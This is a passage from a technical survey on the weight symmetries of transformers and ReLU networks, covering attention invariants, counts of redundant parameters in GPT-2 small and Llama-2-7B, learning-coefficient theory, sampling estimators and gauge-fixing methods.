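Wang and Wang obtain the same group for standard attention and prove that it is maximal, meaning no larger group preserves the function. They assume that the projection matrices have full column rank and that the heads satisfy "head-wise attention controllability", which, judging by its name, concerns how far inputs can steer each head's attention. Their proof shows that the infinitesimal symmetries consist only of one matrix for each head's queries and keys and one for its values and outputs, that any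 symmetry must preserve the attention weights up to the order of the heads, and that the query-key and value-output changes are independent of each other.

Wang and Wang also claim that these symmetries persist through LayerNorm and that a full model's group is the product of its layers' groups. A product would mean that one can choose each layer's changes freely and that no other symmetries exist. The first half is right. The second half is wrong if it refers to all of the model's weights:

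- Rotating the residual stream requires the same R in every layer, so no combination of independent layer symmetries produces it.
- One can move factors between normalisation gains and the matrices that follow them.
- One can rescale ReLU neurons and gated units.

The claim makes more sense if it applies only to the attention matrices, with everything else held fixed. Wang and Wang count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a model with 110 million parameters. Twelve layers of 12 heads, with two free 64×64 matrices per head, give 1,179,648, so their count appears to include only the heads. Their companion paper, *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (2026), also describes RoPE's effect as a reduction per head.

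GPT-2 has exact symmetries outside the group that Wang and Wang consider maximal. Adding any vector to a head's key bias leaves the output unchanged, and so does reordering the neurons of a feedforward block. Wang and Wang cite their tests on GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters as support for maximality, but the large errors from invalid transformations rule out only the transformations they tried.

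LayerNorm's mean subtraction creates a further redundancy in GPT-2's W_Q, W_K and W_V. The single-layer theorem does not include this redundancy because the theorem allows any vector as input. A theorem about an isolated layer can therefore be correct but give an incomplete list of symmetries for the same layer inside a model.

Tran, Vo and colleagues extend their attention group to a whole transformer block by adding permutations, but note that the resulting group is incomplete because it omits the rescaling of ReLU neurons and the scalings and sign flips that LayerNorm allows. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) includes orthogonal transformations as well as permutations and general invertible maps. This wider set made it possible to find straight paths with little or no rise in loss between separately trained GPT-2 models.

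In *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) define a symmetry group for a whole decoder-only language model. The group includes invertible matrices in each head, reorderings of heads and neurons, and a reordering of the residual stream's coordinates that all blocks share. It also includes renumberings of the vocabulary, which preserve the function only if the tokens are renumbered too. The researchers state that the group is not maximal because it leaves out transformations that move scale factors between gains and weights. They also encode the weights as a graph and prove that, under mild rank conditions, two weight settings produce the same graph if and only if the group contains a transformation from one to the other. However, two settings with different graphs can still compute the same function.

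As of June 2026, *Functional Equivalence in Attention* reported no known complete characterisation of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model. This is hard because equivalent models only have to agree on the final output, so their vectors in the residual stream can differ at every layer, as they do in rotated models. One therefore cannot apply the single-layer theorem to each layer in turn without first showing how those vectors are related.

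In September, Nguyen and Montúfar introduced a condition called compositional identifiability, under which complete lists of symmetries for single layers extend to multilayer networks. They apply their framework to multi-head and grouped-query attention, polynomial networks and square linear networks, but not to a full transformer with normalisation and feedforward blocks.

The Jacobian of a very small transformer's outputs with respect to its weights can limit how many independent continuous symmetries are missing from the list. If its kernel at one random weight setting is no larger than the known symmetries account for, the list of continuous symmetries is complete for that model. The test cannot detect discrete symmetries, and it proves nothing about larger models.

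### Networks of neurons

The question is much older for MLPs. In a tanh network, reversing the signs of a neuron's input weights, bias and output weights leaves the network's function unchanged, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, trace the early results. Sussmann gave conditions in 1992 under which the smallest sigmoidal network for a function is unique, and Fefferman showed in 1994 when a tanh network's function determines its architecture and weights up to the standard symmetries. According to Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, Vlačić and Bölcskei proved in 2021 that sign flips and reorderings account for all the redundancy in tanh networks of any architecture.

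ReLU networks are harder because a ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero for many inputs, which can hide the effect of other weights. A hidden symmetry is any redundancy beyond reordering and positive rescaling. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) describes two results from 2020. Rolnick and Kording showed that the weights can be reconstructed from the function, up to reordering and rescaling, if the surfaces in input space where neurons switch on cross for every pair of neurons in adjacent layers and some technical conditions hold. Phuong and Lampert proved that when a network's layers never get wider, a positive-measure set of weight settings has no hidden symmetries. Grigsby and colleagues then claimed the same for networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input.

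A counterexample to part of their argument appeared in 2026. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, considers the function

ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 2) + ReLU(−x_1 − 1) + ReLU(−x_2 − 1) − 6.

Reversing the signs inside all three ReLUs and replacing −6 with −10 gives the same function, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z and the three values of z always add up to −4. For example, both versions give −2 at (3, 3). This network meets the conditions of a lemma that Grigsby and colleagues used to exclude hidden symmetries, so the lemma is false as stated.

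Their conclusion still holds, because Grillo and Montúfar prove more generally that every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two has an open set of weight settings without hidden symmetries. "Most" in Grillo and Montúfar's title refers to architectures, not to weight settings. They also construct an open set of settings that have hidden symmetries even though no neuron can be removed.

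An open set has positive measure, so these exceptions are not negligible, unlike those for a single attention layer. Ramakrishnan shows that in networks with one hidden layer, an arbitrarily small change to the weights can always remove them. In deeper networks they can be common. Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 random weight settings for each of several architectures and computed the rank of the Jacobian over many inputs. The table gives the share of settings where the rank was as high as the known symmetries allow.

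| Width of input and hidden layers | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

These percentages may be slightly too low, because a finite set of inputs can miss part of the rank. The networks were also untrained and very narrow, and had no skip connections, so the percentages are weak evidence about transformers.

One cause that Grigsby and colleagues identify is that the weight between two neurons in adjacent layers has no effect if the neurons are never active together. This has no direct counterpart in a transformer, where neurons in different blocks interact through the residual stream and no single weight connects them.

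Zhang and Bölcskei give a complete list of a different kind for ReLU networks. They translate networks into formulas of a many-valued logic and prove that two non-degenerate networks agree on the unit cube exactly when the axioms of that logic turn one formula into the other. The resulting rewriting rules can change the number of neurons and layers, as in

ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

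Such rules do not form a group that acts on the weights of one architecture, so this completeness theorem does not come with a matching list of invariants.

### Exceptional weight settings and how to find them

Even where a completeness theorem holds, it excludes certain weight settings. One is a rank-deficient attention product, the matrix version of ab = 0 in the toy model. If a column of W_Q is zero, the matching column of W_K has no effect, so its d entries are free. The change of coordinates U can hide the zero column, but it cannot change the rank of the product. Comparing the kth largest singular value of a head's folded product with the largest tests for this deficiency. Factoring W_Q and W_K as Q_1 R_1 and Q_2 R_2, where Q_1 and Q_2 have orthonormal columns, reduces the computation to the singular values of the k×k matrix R_1 R_2^T. If the OV product is zero, as it may be after pruning,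 the head adds nothing to the stream, so its W_Q and W_K are free.

If two heads in a layer have the same QK product, only the sum of their OV products matters. One can then place their W_V matrices side by side, stack their W_O matrices, and insert any invertible 2k×2k matrix and its inverse between them. With k = 64, this doubles the freedom in the two heads' values and outputs from 8,192 dimensions to 16,384. Such heads can be found by computing ‖A_i − A_j‖/‖A_i‖ for every pair in a layer, where A_i is the QK product of head i. With LayerNorm, the products must be centred first. With RoPE, the comparison must be made for every cosine and sine matrix. Heads with query biases must also have the same b_Q W_K^T.

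Some ReLU neurons can be proved dead from the weights alone. The normalised vector that enters a feedforward block has length at most √d, so once the normalisation's gain and bias are folded into a neuron's input weights w and bias b, the neuron's input cannot exceed √d‖w‖ + b. If b is below −√d‖w‖, the neuron never fires on any text. Its output weights can then take any values, and w and b can change slightly, without affecting the model's output. Other neurons may be dead because no text produces the vectors that would activate them, but inactivity on a sample of text doesn't prove this. GELU and SiLU neurons never switch off completely, although their output can round to zero.

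Besides duplicate neurons, two other coincidences in the weights are easy to look for. If a neuron's output weights are all zero, its input weights can change without affecting the model's output. If a normalisation gain is zero, the same is true of the matching row of every matrix that takes the normalised vector as input.

Collisions, where two neurons or heads become identical, also complicate gauge fixing. If two neurons' weights move around each other and end up exchanged, the network is the same as at the start, but any rule that labels one neuron "first" must have moved that label abruptly from one neuron to the other along the way. *No Global Gauge in Neural Weight Space* (Saravanan and Salla) proves that no continuous choice of gauge exists all the way around such a collision.

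A trained checkpoint is unlikely to satisfy these equalities exactly unless someone has pruned it or copied parts of it. The ratios are more useful than a yes-or-no answer because a nearly duplicated head or a nearly rank-deficient product lets the weights change in some directions with almost no effect on the model's output.

In the table below, "complete" means that a theorem rules out other symmetries under the stated conditions. "Valid" means that algebra confirms the listed symmetries but does not rule out others.

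| Component | Symmetries | Invariants | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention without RoPE | two invertible k×k matrices per head, head order | W_Q W_K^T and W_V W_O | complete for one layer with generic weights |
| Attention with RoPE | one nonzero complex number per coordinate pair, one invertible k×k matrix for values, head order | C_m and S_m for each pair, W_V W_O | complete for one layer with generic weights |
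| Grouped-query attention without RoPE | two invertible k×k matrices per shared key-value head, head order within and between groups | each query head's two products | complete for small changes near generic weights |
| Attention biases without RoPE | any shift of b_K, moving b_V W_O into b_O | b_Q W_K^T, and b_O plus the sum of b_V W_O over heads | valid |
| tanh MLP | neuron order and signs | weights up to these signs | complete at any depth |
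| ReLU neurons | order, one positive factor each | w/‖w‖, b/‖w‖ and wu | complete on a dense set for one hidden layer; deep networks can have open sets with more |
| GELU neurons | order | w, b and u | valid |
| SwiGLU units | order, one nonzero factor each | p and qu | valid |
| Bilinear layer | order, two nonzero factors and a swap per unit | symmetrised tensor B | function determines B, but not always the units |
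| Normalisation gains before readers | one nonzero factor per coordinate | folded readers | valid |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm and untied embeddings | one rotation or reflection for the whole model | singular values of folded products, token-to-token matrices | valid |
| Whole transformer | at least the rows above that apply to it | quantities that all of those changes preserve | completeness open |

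## Counting free directions and their effect on the learning coefficient

The known continuous symmetries make about 1 percent of GPT-2 small's 124 million weights and about 0.4 percent of Llama-2-7B's 6.7 billion weights redundant. These shares are lower bounds, since the list of symmetries may be incomplete. The shares exclude reorderings and sign flips because these are discrete.

### Two tallies

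GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, with d = 768, k = 64 and 3,072 neurons per layer. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, with d = 4,096, k = 128 and 11,008 gated units per layer. It uses RoPE, RMSNorm and separate embedding and unembedding matrices, and has no biases.

| Freedom | GPT-2 small | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | 12·12·64² = 589,824 | 32·32·128 = 131,072 |
| Values and outputs | 12·12·64² = 589,824 | 32·32·128² = 16,777,216 |
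| Key and value biases | 2·12·768 = 18,432 | none |
| Neurons or gated units | 0 | 32·11,008 = 352,256 |
| Normalisation gains | 24·768 = 18,432 | 65·4,096 = 266,240 |
| LayerNorm biases | 24·768 = 18,432 | none |
| Mean subtraction | 12·9,218 + 1,024 = 111,640 | none |
| Rotations of the stream | 0 | 4,096·4,095/2 = 8,386,560 |
| Equal shift of all logits | 768 | 4,096 |
| Total | 1,347,352 | 25,917,440 |
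| Share of all weights | 1.08% | 0.38% |

For GPT-2, the first two rows add up to the 1,179,648 dimensions in Wang and Wang's count. The mean-subtraction row comes from LayerNorm. Each layer has one free number for every column of W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_in (5,376 in total), and one for every row of W_O and W_out and each of the two output biases (3,842 in total). Each of the 1,024 position vectors also has one.

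GPT-2's tied embeddings remove the rotations and the freedom in the final normalisation, so only 24 of its 25 norms appear in the table. They still allow one shift, which adds a vector to every row of W_E and subtracts it from every position vector. This leaves the stream unchanged and changes all the logits at a position by the same amount.

RoPE greatly reduces the Llama total. Without it, queries and keys would have as much freedom as values and outputs, and the total would be 42.6 million.

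Adding the rows together is valid only if no direction appears twice. In the Llama model, rotations are the only listed change that affects W_E, and only the gain row changes the gains. The remaining rows act on separate sets of matrices, so for generic weights no direction in one row is a combination of directions in the others. The easy mistakes are within rows:

- The matrix U counts once per head, although it changes both W_Q and W_K.
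- The k² dimensions of M already include rotating, rescaling and mixing the value coordinates.
- The rotation R counts once for the whole model, not once per layer.

Both totals leave out the joint rescaling of everything written to the stream, which is not quite exact.

### Functional dimension

The functional dimension of an architecture is the number of independent directions in which a small change to generic weights changes the function. A paper at ICML 2026, *Generic Fibers and Functional Dimension of Multi-Head Attention*, proves that multi-head attention has no hidden symmetries at generic weights and derives its functional dimension from that. If the only continuous freedoms are the two k×k matrices per head, a layer with H heads has 4Hdk weights and 2Hk² redundant dimensions, which leaves

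4Hdk − 2Hk² = 2Hk(2d − k).

Each head therefore contributes k(2d − k) dimensions for its QK product and the same number for its OV product. This is the dimension of the set of d×d matrices with rank at most k. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) uses it to count the parameters of whole stacks of attention layers. For one attention layer of GPT-2 small, which has 2,359,296 weights, the total over all heads is 2,260,992 dimensions.

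Most models set k = d/H, so the number of attention weights is 4d² regardless of the number of heads. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* shows that the redundant share is then 1/(2H). This is 50 percent for one head, 12.5 percent for 4 heads, 4.2 percent for 12 heads and 0.8 percent for 64 heads. With RoPE, the share is about half as large because nearly all the query-key freedom disappears.

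The ICML paper tested whether this matters in practice by varying the number of heads at a fixed parameter count and measuring how many bits the model could memorise. Capacity per parameter changed with the number of heads, but most of that variation disappeared when the researchers divided capacity by the functional dimension instead.

This is good evidence that redundant weights store nothing, but it doesn't show that a model should have as many heads as possible. Going from 12 heads to 64 removes redundancy equal to only about 3 percent of the attention weights. Heads with k = 1 would waste the fewest weights, but each could compare tokens along only one direction. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* describes the usual choice of k = d/H as a compromise between wasting weights and limiting what each head can compare. It also suggests that some of the benefit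 attributed to multiple heads may come from having more non-redundant weights. The memorisation result fits that suggestion, though memorising is only part of what a language model has to do.

### Volume and the learning coefficient

The learning coefficient λ measures how quickly the volume of good weight settings shrinks as the standard for "good" becomes stricter. Take a minimum of the loss, and let V(δ) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than δ. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, give the general form for small δ:

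V(δ) ≈ c δ^λ (log 1/δ)^(μ − 1)

Here c is a constant, and the whole number μ is the multiplicity, which is usually 1. Researchers often call λ the local learning coefficient because this formula describes the neighbourhood of one minimum.

Suppose the excess loss is w_1² + … + w_N². The settings with excess loss below δ form a ball of radius √δ, whose volume is proportional to δ^(N/2), so λ = N/2. Now suppose the loss doesn't depend on w_N. Making δ a hundred times smaller shrinks the region tenfold in every other direction but not at all along w_N. The volume is then proportional to δ^((N−1)/2), so each flat direction lowers λ by 1/2. If the loss grows as w⁴ in some direction, the region's width along it is proportional to δ^(1/4), so that direction adds 1/4 to λ instead of 1/2.

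The toy network y = a·b·x can have a simple flat direction or a more degenerate minimum, depending on the target value of ab. If the target is 6, the loss near (2, 3) is proportional to (ab − 6)², and the good settings form a strip around the curve ab = 6 with a width proportional to √δ. So λ is ½, compared with 1 for two weights that both matter. If the target is 0, the good settings near (0, 0) satisfy |ab| < √δ. They form a cross along the two axes, and its area inside the square where a and b are between −1 and 1 is 4√δ(1 + ½ log 1/δ). λ is again ½, but the logarithm makes the multiplicity 2. The loss has no second-order term at (0, 0), so its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is zero there, and someone relying on the Hessian alone would conclude that neither weight matters.

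### One query-key pair at full and lower rank

In *Symmetries and Singularities*, Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026) calculate λ exactly for the query and key weights of one attention head. They freeze the rest of a graph-processing model and train W_Q and W_K to reproduce the attention probabilities of a teacher head whose QK product is C. They assume that every small change to the product changes these probabilities detectably. Under this assumption, the loss near the teacher behaves like ‖W_Q W_K^T − C‖², so the problem becomes matrix factorization.

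If C has rank k, the pair has 2dk weights and exactly k² flat directions, and the loss is quadratic in all the others. Therefore

λ = (2dk − k²)/2.

For a head of GPT-2's size, this is (98,304 − 4,096)/2 = 47,104. In a real GPT-2 head, LayerNorm breaks the assumption unless the product is centred, in which case d − 1 replaces d.

If C has a lower rank r, the formula is

λ = r(2d − r)/2 + [(d − r)(k − r) − ⌊(k − r)²/4⌋]/2

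where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The multiplicity is 2 if k − r is odd and 1 otherwise. With d = 4 and k = 2, the pair has 16 weights, which divide up as follows:

| Rank of C | Quadratic directions | Flat directions from U | Remaining directions | λ | Multiplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 12/2 = 6 | 1 |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 7/2 + 3/2 = 5 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 + 7/2 = 3.5 | 1 |

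Subtracting k² = 4 from the 16 weights and halving gives 6 in every row, which is wrong at lower rank because some choices of U no longer move the weights. At rank 1, Varadarajan and colleagues take the second columns of W_Q and W_K to be zero, and rescaling a zero column changes nothing, so only three of the four dimensions of U still produce a flat direction. At rank 0, both matrices are zero and no dimension of U does.

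Subtracting the correct number of flat directions doesn't work either. At rank 1 it gives (16 − 3)/2 = 6.5, which is further from the true value of 5. The error comes from the six remaining directions. After a change of coordinates, they form a column V and a row S of three numbers each, and they contribute ‖VS‖² = ‖V‖²‖S‖² to the loss. This has the same form as the toy network's ab = 0, with vectors in place of numbers. The contribution is zero if either vector is zero, however large the other is, so the region of low loss is much bigger than it would be if each of the six numbers added its own squared term. Together they add 3/2 to λ instead of 3. The Hessian is zero along these directions, so half its rank gives only 3.5.

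In a head of GPT-2's size, going from rank 64 to rank 63 lowers λ from 47,104 to 46,752, the same reduction that 704 extra flat directions would cause.

Varadarajan and colleagues also prove that λ and the multiplicity are the same everywhere on an orbit. Inserting U and its inverse is a smooth, invertible change of weights that preserves the loss, so it cannot change the exponent. Finite symmetries don't change λ either, because they only multiply the volume by a constant.

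But weights that compute the same function can have different λ. The lower-rank formula applies where the unused columns of W_Q and W_K are both zero, and other weights can give the same product. For example, take d = 4, k = 2 and C = 0 again, with W_Q zero and W_K of full rank. Near this point the product is small only if all eight entries of W_Q are small, so λ is 8/2 = 4. When both matrices were zero, λ was 3.5, although both settings give every token the same score. No choice of U turns one setting into the other, just as no rescaling turns (0, 5) into (0, 0) in the toy network.

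Varadarajan and colleagues leave such points for future work. They did not check their formula against sampling estimates. Their result applies to one head in a frozen model, and adding such results together does not give the coefficient for a whole transformer, where changes in one layer can compensate for changes in another.

### Why symmetry cannot favour one solution

Singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that λ comes from, predicts that Bayesian learning favors solutions with low λ. For n training examples, the total probability near a solution is roughly proportional to n^(−λ) times a factor that depends on how well the solution fits the data. If two solutions fit equally well, the one whose λ is lower by 1 receives about n times as much probability, ignoring constants and logarithms.

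Every full-rank QK product has the same k² flat directions, whatever the head has learned. They lower λ by k²/2 for every full-rank solution, so they cancel in any comparison between two such solutions. The same is true of the other symmetries in the tally. This freedom therefore can't explain why training reaches one solution rather than another. It can matter when comparing architectures, which have different amounts of it.

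Rank loss is different because only some solutions have it. Two heads with identical attention, or a neuron that never fires, also lower λ for the solutions that contain them. Low λ may therefore be why training tends toward simple solutions, though this prediction is about Bayesian learning, which gradient descent only resembles.

Trained matrices almost never lose rank exactly, so the exact λ of a trained head will usually be the full-rank value. A singular value of 0.0001 counts as much as one of 10. Distinguishing them requires a version of λ that ignores very small effects.

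### The effective parameter count

In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) define a learning coefficient λ(δ) at a chosen loss scale δ instead of letting δ go to zero. It is the slope of log V(δ) against log δ. Their example is a single weight with loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. At larger losses the quartic term dominates and λ(δ) is about ¼, while at smaller losses the quadratic term dominates and λ(δ) is ½. The two terms are equal at w = c, so the change happens when the loss is around c⁴, or about 0.0001 for c = 0.1. The paper gives c^(1/4) instead of c⁴, which appears to be a slip.

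They also replace the training loss. Two different functions can have the same average loss, and a trained model is rarely at an exact minimum. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore measure the mean squared difference between a changed model's outputs and the original's on the training data. This "behavioural loss" is zero at the model's own weights by definition. The effective parameter count is

N_eff(δ) = 2λ_B(δ)

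where λ_B(δ) is the coefficient for the behavioural loss. If N_free of a model's N weights are flat directions and the loss is quadratic in all the others, N_eff is simply N − N_free.

Bushnaq and colleagues separate the freedom that every transformer has, such as k² dimensions per head for values and outputs, from the additional freedom of a particular trained network. They describe three sources of the latter:

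- **Activations that span too few dimensions.** If some combination of a layer's inputs is zero on all the training data, one weight becomes free for each output of the next matrix.
- **Gradients that span too few dimensions.** If the output is insensitive to some direction in a layer, the weights that write to that direction have no first-order effect, though they may still have a higher-order one.
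- **Units that switch on together.** If s ReLU neurons are active on exactly the same training examples, the layer acts on them linearly, and they can have up to s² free dimensions instead of the usual s.

LayerNorm's mean subtraction leaves a dimension missing for every possible input, so the GPT-2 tally includes it. The other cases generally hold only on the data, so they are not gauge freedoms. Attention has a counterpart to synchronised neurons. Two heads in a layer with the same attention patterns on the training data gain the same 2k² extra dimensions as two heads with equal QK products.

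These sources can overlap. If the inputs to a group of synchronised neurons span fewer than s dimensions, some of the s² dimensions have already been counted. Bushnaq and colleagues correct for this by replacing s with the number of dimensions the inputs span.

The additional freedom may be much larger than the architectural kind. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* compares its own estimate, that about 90 percent of attention weights are meaningful, with pruning experiments that suggest 10 to 20 percent. The comparison is loose, because being able to delete a weight doesn't mean it could take any value. But exact symmetry can't account for a gap of that size. The main weakness of N_eff is that nobody knows how to choose δ. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest basing it on the question at hand, for instance on how much models trained from different random seeds vary.

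### What the freedom does to sampling

For most networks, nobody can calculate λ, so researchers estimate it by sampling. Starting from the trained weights w_0, they take many small gradient steps with added random noise, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). A penalty proportional to γ‖w − w_0‖² keeps the samples nearby. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w_0)

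where β controls how strongly the sampler prefers low loss. An exactly flat direction adds nothing to the average loss, so in principle the estimator accounts for every symmetry without anyone having to list them.

In practice, the penalty depends on the choice of gauge. In the toy network with target 6, a quadratic approximation gives

λ̂ = ½ · s / (s + γ/(2nβ)), with s = a² + b².

The true value is ½. If γ is 26 times nβ, the estimate is 0.25 at (2, 3) and 0.37 at (6, 1), although both settings compute 6x and have the same λ. A weaker penalty reduces this bias but lets the sampler move further along the orbit. At (60, 0.1), s is 3,600 instead of 13, so the loss is far steeper across the curve. A step size that worked at the start may overshoot there.

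Hitchcock and Hoogland tested samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights. These networks have the same kind of freedom as attention heads and an exact formula for λ. Plain SGLD could be right on average for some step sizes, but a significant fraction of its runs diverged at those step sizes. Its error also varied with degeneracy, the property λ measures, with estimates that were accurate at ordinary optimal weight settings and consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. Versions that adapt the step size to each weight worked over a wider range of step sizes and varied less, but their estimates were systematically too high at the ordinary settings.

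The estimates also vary with settings that should not affect them. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) estimated λ for a single trained model, and the results varied by orders of magnitude with γ and the step size. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), sampling gave stable estimates for a whole small model (116.7 ± 2.2) and for one feedforward block, but a negative estimate for a single dead unit. Sampling is therefore a poor way to confirm that a particular direction is flat.

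If GPT-2 small had only the listed freedoms and the loss were quadratic in every other direction, λ would be (124,439,808 − 1,347,352)/2, or about 61.5 million. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) reports estimates of λ in the hundreds for Pythia models with millions to billions of parameters, and warns that they may be systematically biased. Architectural symmetry lowers λ by about 1 percent in GPT-2, so it explains almost none of the gap between half the parameter count and such estimates. The rest must come from degeneracy specific to the trained models, from the sampler, or from both.

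Differences between estimates are more trustworthy than the estimates themselves, provided that γ, β and the step size stay the same. If the two models also share an architecture, the contribution of the known symmetries in theory cancels in the difference. It would also help to move both models to a balanced gauge before sampling, where the matrices in each pair that can exchange scale have equal norms, so that the penalty doesn't treat equivalent weights differently.

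## Comparing weights by invariants, a fixed gauge or alignment

Two copies of the same model can have completely different stored weights, so subtracting one set from the other is not a meaningful comparison. One remedy is to compare invariants such as the QK product, which suits questions about what a component does. Fixing a gauge puts every model into the same standard form, which helps when one needs actual matrices to store, average or train further. Alignment moves one model along its orbit until its weights are as close as possible to the other's, and can show which head or neuron in one model corresponds to which in the other.

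### Comparing invariants

One can measure how much fine-tuning changed a head by comparing its QK product before and after, and the choice of U does not affect the result. The main drawback is size, because W_Q and W_K together have 2dk entries and their product has d². For a head of Llama-2-7B, the two matrices have 1.05 million entries and the product has 16.8 million. The products for all 1,024 heads would have about 17 billion entries, more than twice the number of weights in the model.

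Measuring the distance between two products does not require building either of them. If A and B are one head's W_Q and W_K, and A' and B' are the other's, then

‖AB^T − A'B'^T‖² = tr(A^T A · B^T B) + tr(A'^T A' · B'^T B') − 2 tr(A^T A' · B'^T B),

where every matrix inside a trace is only k×k. If the heads are nearly identical, this subtracts large, almost equal numbers, so it needs double precision. In a RoPE model, the same formula works for each pair's cosine and sine matrices.

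Products are less convenient for merging models because the average of two QK products can have rank 2k, which is too high for a head of width k to represent.

Comparing products entry by entry also assumes that both models use the same residual stream coordinates. A fine-tuned copy normally keeps the original's coordinates, but separately trained models differ by a rotation. The singular values of the folded products do not depend on that rotation, but they contain no information about directions, so two heads can have the same singular values and do different things. For example, the diagonal matrices with entries (4, 1) and (1, 4) have the same singular values, but a head with the first matrix matches tokens mainly on the first coordinate, while a head with the second matches them mainly on the second.

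### Three gauges for one head

The following example has d = k = 2 and no RoPE. All four rows of the table give the same product W_Q W_K^T, the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1.

| Gauge | W_Q | W_K | ‖W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖² | Freedom left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | rows (4, 4) and (0, 1) | rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1) | 33 + 3 = 36 | any invertible U |
| Balanced | rows (1.2, 1.6) and (−0.8, 0.6) | same as W_Q | 5 + 5 = 10 | rotations and reflections |
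| Singular-value | rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) | same as W_Q | 5 + 5 = 10 | one sign per column |
| Identity | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) | rows (4, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 + 17 = 19 | none |

The balanced gauge requires W_Q^T W_Q = W_K^T W_K, so the columns of W_Q have the same lengths and pairwise angles as the columns of W_K. In the example, W_Q and W_K are equal only because W_Q W_K^T is symmetric with positive eigenvalues.

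Balanced weights have the smallest total squared norm on their orbit. A small change of coordinates U = I + εX changes ‖W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖² by 2ε tr((W_Q^T W_Q − W_K^T W_K)X) to first order, which is zero for every X only if the weights are balanced. Applying the same rotation to the columns of both matrices keeps them balanced, so with k = 64, 2,016 of the original 4,096 dimensions of freedom remain.

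The singular-value gauge also removes the rotations. If the product has the singular value decomposition LΣR^T, with its k largest singular values in decreasing order, one sets

W_Q = LΣ^½ and W_K = RΣ^½.

The columns are now perpendicular and sorted by singular value. One can still flip the sign of the same column in both matrices, and if m singular values are equal, one can rotate the corresponding m columns into each other.

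Nearly equal singular values also cause trouble. If a head's matrix is diagonal with entries 4.001 and 4, changing both off-diagonal entries from 0 to 0.001 turns the singular vectors by about 32 degrees, although the head has hardly changed. Comparing column 17 of two heads in this gauge is therefore safe only if the 17th singular value is well separated from its neighbours.

For values and outputs, the balance condition is W_V^T W_V = W_O W_O^T, and the rest is the same. In a RoPE model, putting queries and keys into the singular-value gauge would generally change the function. One can only balance each coordinate pair, by giving Q_m and K_m the same Frobenius norm, which leaves one free angle per pair.

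### Setting W_Q to the identity

The identity gauge requires a square W_Q, so a single head must have k = d. If k is smaller, setting U to the inverse of the k × k block in the first k rows of W_Q still turns that block into the identity. This leaves no gauge freedom, but it depends on an arbitrary choice of k residual stream coordinates, and it amplifies rounding errors when the block is nearly singular.

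Karbevski and Mijoski (2026), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, concatenate a layer's query matrices into one d×d matrix, W_Q, and set it to the identity. They do this by changing the coordinates of the residual stream, because changing coordinates inside each head cannot achieve it. If the stream x becomes xW_Q, its entries are already the queries, and every other matrix that reads from the stream is multiplied on the left by W_Q^-1 to compensate. They prove that this works exactly for one layer of a transformer without normalisation. It generally doesn't work for all layers at once, because the skip connections keep the same coordinates throughout the model and each layer has a different W_Q.

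They also trained a small GPT-style model, with normalisation, in which W_Q was the identity in all 12 layers. It had 117 million parameters and reached a validation loss of 2.944, the same as a standard model with 124 million. Two standard models with about 117 million parameters reached 2.955 and 2.956. Each result comes from a single run. The models without a learned W_Q used a higher learning rate chosen by search, while the standard models kept the usual one.

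Gauge freedom accounts for only a twelfth of the 7.1 million weights that the experiment removed, since the query-key freedom of such a model has 589,824 dimensions. The other eleven-twelfths can affect the function, though the model evidently learned to do without them.

### What training does to the balance

Under gradient flow, W_Q^T W_Q − W_K^T W_K stays constant, so a head never becomes more or less balanced. With A for W_Q and B for W_K, the rates of change of the two terms are

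d(A^T A)/dt = −A^T ∇_A L − (∇_A L)^T A

d(B^T B)/dt = −B^T ∇_B L − (∇_B L)^T B.

The gradient identity used earlier to check symmetries, A^T ∇_A L = (∇_B L)^T B, makes the two right-hand sides equal.

In the toy network y = abx, gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant. If the target is 56x, gradient flow takes the weights (a, b) from (4, 1) to (8, 7), and from (1, 4) to (7, 8). Both end points compute the same function, and initialisation alone determines which one training reaches. The ratio of the two weights still moves towards 1 as they grow, because the fixed difference between their squares becomes small relative to the squares.

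A head has fewer conserved quantities than symmetries. The conserved matrix is symmetric, so with k = 64 it contains 2,080 independent numbers, compared with 4,096 symmetry directions. Nguyen and Montúfar explain that a symmetry direction gives a conserved quantity only if it is the gradient of some function of the weights. Rotations do not meet this condition, so with k = 2 there are four independent symmetries but only three conservation laws. The balanced gauge also leaves rotations free.

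Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures*, list the conserved quantities of other components:

- In a SwiGLU unit, the squared norm of the output vector minus that of the up vector stays constant.
- In a RoPE head, ‖Q_m‖² − ‖K_m‖² stays constant for each coordinate pair.
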